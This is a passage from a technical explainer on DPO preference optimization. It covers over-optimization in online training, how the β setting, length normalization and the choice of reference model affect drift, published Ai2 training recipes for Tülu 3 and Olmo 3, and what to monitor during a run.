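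The argument about information is correct, but it limits only what a perfect learner could extract from the data. DPO is not a perfect learner, and fresh responses can help it use what the preference model has already learned by directing training to the comparisons that matter for the policy's current behaviour. The two explanations are then compatible, because a good preference model provides judgments that carry over to new responses, and sampling from the policy determines which responses are judged. The evidence for the role of sampling is stronger, because two research groups varied the age of the responses while keeping the source of the labels the same.

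### Online training also over-optimizes

Fresh samples raise the peak win rate but do not prevent the decline. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the online win rates also fell at high KL divergence on all four datasets. Online training uses the proxy to score the policy's unusual responses, but the proxy became less accurate on new responses as training went on, because they grew less like the pairs it had learned from.

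Lanchantin and colleagues saw several forms of this. Responses to general instructions grew longer during online training because the reward model favoured length, so they chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Online training on instructions alone also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. In the math runs, the policy's choice of each next token became much less varied with both DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no loss of variety, but they measured variety on responses from the frozen copy, so the measurement could not have revealed a loss.

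Repeated rounds of training can cause instability even when the judge makes no mistakes. Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze IPO when each round's policy generates the data for the next round and may also become the next reference model.

Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 75% of the time and the first reference gives each response half the time. IPO with penalty coefficient $\tau$ then adds $0.25/\tau$ to the log-ratio gap, or 2.5 nats at $\tau=0.1$, so the policy picks $y_1$ 92% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next round adds another 2.5 nats:

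| Round | Fixed reference | Reference replaced every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 99.995% |

The policy stays close to each round's reference, but it moves steadily away from the original one and loses almost all its variety. After $k$ rounds, the effective penalty coefficient is only $\tau/k$.

A fixed reference does not guarantee stability if preferences are circular. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each 75% of the time. A policy that leans towards $b$ generates more of $b$, so $a$ looks best in the next round and $c$ in the round after. With a uniform reference and all data from the current policy, a small imbalance shrinks by 28% a round at $\tau=0.2$. At $\tau=0.1$ it grows by 44% a round, and the policy keeps switching between favourites.

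Chen and colleagues prove that loss of variety and persistent oscillation can both occur when updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the current policy. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and they find similar behaviour in DPO.

In practice, however, replacing the reference sometimes helps. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed during online training on math, responses could collapse to a very short length, and accuracy fell. Updating the reference along with the copy of the model that generates responses made training more stable. Their runs were limited in length and used a reliable check on every answer, so they do not show that a moving reference remains safe over many rounds with a learned judge.

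## Published training recipes: how closely to hold a model to its reference

Developers still have to decide how far a policy should move from its reference, even if they use a new loss or train online. Those who publish their recipes mostly control this distance with ordinary settings, such as $\beta$, the learning rate and the amount of data. The most detailed recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which releases its models' training data and code as well as their weights.

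### From three epochs to one

Early open recipes trained for a long time. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, was trained for three epochs with $\beta=0.1$, according to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). Its developers noticed overfitting but saw no harm to performance, so they kept the final checkpoint. Ai2 adopted the recipe for Tülu 2. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that training was stable for models of up to 70 billion parameters and improved open-ended answers, but also made them longer.

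For the next version, Ai2 compared several settings on UltraFeedback, starting from an early fine-tuned model. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives the average score over a set of benchmarks:

| Method | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |
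| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |

At $\beta=5$, training for three epochs instead of one turned a 1.6-point gain into a 2.3-point drop. A lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$ recovered much of the difference, while a smaller $\beta$ made the drop far worse. The number of epochs, the learning rate and $\beta$ can therefore partly substitute for one another.

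The team concluded that only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model. But they tried six settings of that loss and only one of ordinary DPO, which ran for three epochs. The ordinary DPO run scored within the range of the three-epoch length-normalized runs, so the advantage of length-normalized DPO may come from shorter training.

### Why β = 5 can be a weak restraint

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. Length-normalized DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens in the response, $|y|$, so the margin becomes

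$$m = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If both responses have the same length, this equals the ordinary margin with $\beta/|y|$ in place of $\beta$. The restraint at a given $\beta$ therefore depends on the length of the responses:

| Tokens in each response | Equivalent $\beta$ in ordinary DPO | Log-ratio gap at a margin of 2 |
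|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 20 nats |
| 500 | 0.01 | 200 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 4,000 nats |

In every row the gap is 0.4 nats per token. For a 500-token answer, a value of 5 is ten times as loose as Zephyr's 0.1, even though the number is fifty times as large.

Length normalization also removes one reason training favors longer responses. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises every token's log-ratio by 0.1. The unnormalized log-ratio gap grows by 10 nats even though training has favored neither response's tokens, while the normalized gap doesn't change.

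Papers don't always distinguish the original DPO loss from the length-normalized one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trains eight open models with the normalized loss, using $\beta=5$ for seven and 0.5 for the other. It also wrongly describes the original DPO objective as inherently length-normalized. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the difference correctly and uses each loss in separate experiments.

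The learning rate matters too, because $\beta$ also scales each step of plain gradient descent. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* rescales the loss to remove this effect, so a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ with the original loss at $\beta=0.01$ corresponds to $2\times10^{-6}$ with the rescaled loss.

Two runs with the same $\beta$, learning rate and data can still differ in their number of updates. *WildTrace* (2026) describes an outside group's DPO run on Ai2's Olmo 3 7B that kept all three the same as Ai2's but used batches of 32 pairs instead of 128, which makes one epoch about 8,100 updates instead of 2,000.

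### The settings for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is Ai2's later family of models, with a Think version that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the normalized loss and the single epoch:

| | Tülu 3, 8B and 70B | Olmo 3 Think, 7B and 32B | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, length-normalized | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ and $2\times10^{-7}$ | $8\times10^{-8}$ and $7\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
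| Epochs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference pairs | 271,000 and 334,000 | 150,000 and 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Source of responses | A pool of models, including the starting model | Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | The same two models, plus pairs judged by GPT-4.1 |
| Extra loss term | None | None | None |
| Basis for selection | Development benchmarks | Benchmarks and informal tests | Benchmarks, informal tests and answer length |

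Olmo 3's developers tuned the number of preference pairs because more data did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then leveled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not leveled off by then. As a compromise between tasks, the developers trained the final models on more pairs than was best for AlpacaEval.

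Training for one epoch on fewer pairs is a form of early stopping, but it differs from taking an intermediate checkpoint from a long run. Ai2 lowered the learning rate steadily until the end of each run, so a short run finishes with small steps, while a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has been trained only with large ones.

In the Tülu 3 experiments, more data helped if it added new prompts. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts hardly changed the average score and slightly lowered scores on three benchmarks. Including the starting model's own responses improved results, which agrees with the evidence on coverage, though only about 7% of the final dataset for the 8B model came from the part built around those responses.

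Olmo 3's data seem to go against that evidence, since two outside models wrote most of the responses. The developers argue that a clear difference in quality within each pair matters most. When they updated their older data pipeline with better models, both responses were often good, and performance did not improve. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst response raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

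According to the squeezing argument, training a policy to reject responses it would rarely write should be risky. Training for only one epoch and, for the Think models, using a very low learning rate may have kept the damage small, but the developers did not test this. Developers still use DPO to train newer open models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of Apertus 1.5 8B, in which DPO comes after reinforcement learning rather than before it, as in Olmo 3.

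### Whether to add a supervised loss

None of these recipes adds a supervised loss on the chosen responses, and one Olmo 3 experiment suggests why adding one might hurt. Supervised fine-tuning of a development version of the 7B Think model on the chosen Qwen responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs containing the same responses raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the Qwen responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. If so, a supervised loss would keep training the policy to imitate the worse responses.

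In other runs, a supervised loss prevented a collapse. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained the fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B model with a variant of DPO that uses groups of eight responses. It reports average mathematics scores at an earlier step and at step 1,139:

| Supervised loss | $\beta$ | Earlier score (step) | Score at step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 38.2 (200) | 0.0 |
| Yes | 2 | 50.6 (500) | 46.5 |
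| Yes | 5 | 50.7 (600) | 47.2 |
| Yes | 10 | 51.2 (600) | 50.4 |
| Yes | 15 | 51.1 (1,100) | 49.6 |

Without the supervised loss, the model ended up solving none of the problems. With it, scores still fell, though less at larger $\beta$. If the earlier steps are the best of many checkpoints, chance alone would produce a small fall afterwards, which could account for the 0.8-point drop at $\beta=10$ but not for the much larger collapse to zero.

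### How small β can be

Liu and colleagues asked whether the common setting of $\beta=0.1$ in ordinary DPO holds models too tightly. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs, selected checkpoints by validation loss and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
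| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | **10.5%** |
| 0.01 | **16.3%** | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate |

Both models did best with a $\beta$ well below 0.1, and both got worse at slightly lower values. For Tülu 2, halving $\beta$ from its best value left the model worse than before training, and halving it again made its output degenerate. The best $\beta$ is uncertain because a win rate near 16% on 804 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Validation loss also doesn't reliably show when quality peaks, so a different $\beta$ might have done best if other checkpoints had been chosen.

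The degenerate Tülu 2 model still gave the chosen response the higher probability in 68% of validation pairs, compared with 54% for the best model. As $\beta$ fell, a small share of tokens changed in probability far more than the rest. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and answers became longer. A penalty on the log-ratio of a whole response does little to prevent this, because a large change in one token can be masked by small changes in hundreds of others.

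### A stronger reference model

The reference need not be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which score 20.6% and 34.4% on the same test. The best results over all values of $\beta$ were:

| Trained model | Reference: starting model | Reference: Mistral Instruct | Reference: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
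| Mistral 7B | 16.3% | **20.3%** | 15.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.5% | 7.9% | **11.2%** |

A stronger reference helped in two of the four combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the trained model, since Mistral 7B and Mistral Instruct share a base model, and Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2. Four combinations are too few to establish this.

In both successful cases the best $\beta$ was 1, about fifty to a hundred times larger than with the starting model as reference. The margin shows why. Let $\Delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, and define $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the same way for the reference. The ordinary DPO margin is then

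$$m=\beta\,(\Delta_\pi-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference strongly prefers the chosen response, with $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=5$, and the policy is indifferent. At $\beta=1$ the margin is −5, and the pair keeps a large weight until the policy prefers the chosen response at least as strongly as the reference does. At $\beta=0.01$ the reference changes the margin by only 0.05. With a large $\beta$, DPO therefore partly trains the policy to copy the reference's preferences. This would fit the best Mistral result, which fell just short of the reference's score.

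### The case against the reference

Yang and colleagues warned that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still prefers the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, add that the pair's weight also falls too early when the reference prefers the rejected response. They call such pairs pessimistic and the problem premature satisfaction. For example, if $\beta=1$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$, the margin is already 2 and the weight only 0.12 when training reaches $\Delta_\pi=-1$, where the policy still prefers the rejected response.

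Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, treats a pessimistic reference as neutral:

$$m=\beta\,\big(\Delta_\pi-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}\big)$$

In the example the margin becomes −1 and the weight rises to 0.73, six times as large. The loss is unchanged for pairs on which the reference prefers the chosen response. (Yuan and colleagues abbreviate the method to HyPO, but it is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty.)

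The effect is weaker at the small values of $\beta$ that developers use. With $\beta=0.01$, the same pair has a weight of 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under Hybrid-DPO. The change matters only if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by around 100 nats or more, which is possible for long responses.

With the same starting model, reference and settings, Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across benchmarks, but for a version that adds a stronger reference and a fixed extra margin. In their ablation on Llama 3 8B, the full version scored an average of 8.9 points higher than DPO. Without the two additions, it scored 4.7 points higher, so the change to pessimistic pairs accounts for about half of the gain.

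Part of that gain may come from length. The log-probability of a response is a sum of negative terms, so the reference often gives a longer response a lower probability whatever its quality. If judges prefer longer answers, many pairs will look pessimistic for that reason alone. On Mistral 7B Instruct, Hybrid-DPO raised the unadjusted win rate from 31.4% to 47.9%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 35.1% to 38.9%.

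Pessimistic pairs are also common. Yuan and colleagues found that they made up about 45% of UltraFeedback, even under a reference already trained on preferences. Hybrid-DPO removes some of the restraint on the policy for all of these pairs, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge can amplify errors when the label is wrong and the reference is right. They trained for only one epoch, so their results do not show whether quality would decline sooner with longer training.

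### Training without a reference

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, removes the reference from the loss altogether. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and demands a fixed lead $\gamma$:

$$m=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma$$

The argument for training without a reference is that a model generates text from its own probabilities alone, so training should compare those probabilities directly. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, SimPO, which has no reference, had length-adjusted win rates 3 to 6 points higher than DPO's in all four main settings. TR-DPO, which keeps a reference but updates it during training, also beat DPO in all four. Both results suggest that a fixed reference can lower a model's score on this kind of test.

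Other comparisons favor keeping the reference model. In the Tülu 3 experiments, two SimPO runs, which train without a reference model, averaged 51.8 and 52.9, below the starting model's 55.7. The average covers mathematics, knowledge and safety as well as chat, so SimPO may improve chat while weakening other skills. Better settings might also have closed the gap.

Liu and colleagues tested a simpler change, removing the reference from DPO without adding length normalization or a target lead. Their best version reached 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.3% for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. They prove that this loss corresponds to an RLHF objective with a bonus for variety instead of the KL penalty. The bonus keeps the policy from becoming too certain, but it doesn't favor text that resembles the starting model's.

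SimPO needs only one model in memory during training. DPO can also train with one model in memory if developers compute the reference model's log-probabilities for all stored pairs once, before training starts.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 dropped the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage that follows DPO, and reports that this did not cause over-optimization. Programs checked many of the answers in that stage, and such checks give a policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward does. But when the developers trained only on following precise instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as instruction-following scores rose. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented the fall.

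### What to watch during a run

No value of $\beta$ is safe in every setting, so developers have to observe the drift itself. The most direct measure is the KL divergence on sampled responses, estimated at each checkpoint on the same held-out prompts. Dividing by response length also helps, because 30 nats is a large change over 60 tokens and a small one over 3,000.

The log-probability of held-out chosen responses takes less compute to track, because it doesn't require generating new text. A fall is normal, but a sudden or accelerating one is a reason to read the policy's samples and see what has become more likely instead.

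Answer length is the easiest sign of over-optimization to measure. A steady rise suggests that the policy is exploiting length or has become less likely to end its answers. Olmo 3 countered this by removing chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens.

Only evaluating the quality of the model's outputs can show whether drift from the reference is harmful. The evaluation needs to cover several checkpoints and several kinds of task, because skills peak at different times. DPO raised Olmo 3 Think 7B's score on AIME 2025 from 57.6 to 62.7 but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 77.9 to 75.9. Detecting small declines also takes many prompts. When win rates are near 50%, distinguishing two checkpoints that differ by three percentage points takes about 2,200 independent comparisons for each, though using the same prompts for both reduces the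 number.

If more training follows DPO, the checkpoint with the highest scores may not be the best one to keep. Limiting response length in Olmo 3 Instruct lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but the model with shorter responses improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and ended with better results. Runs that started from the higher-scoring model tended to become unstable or deteriorate earlier.
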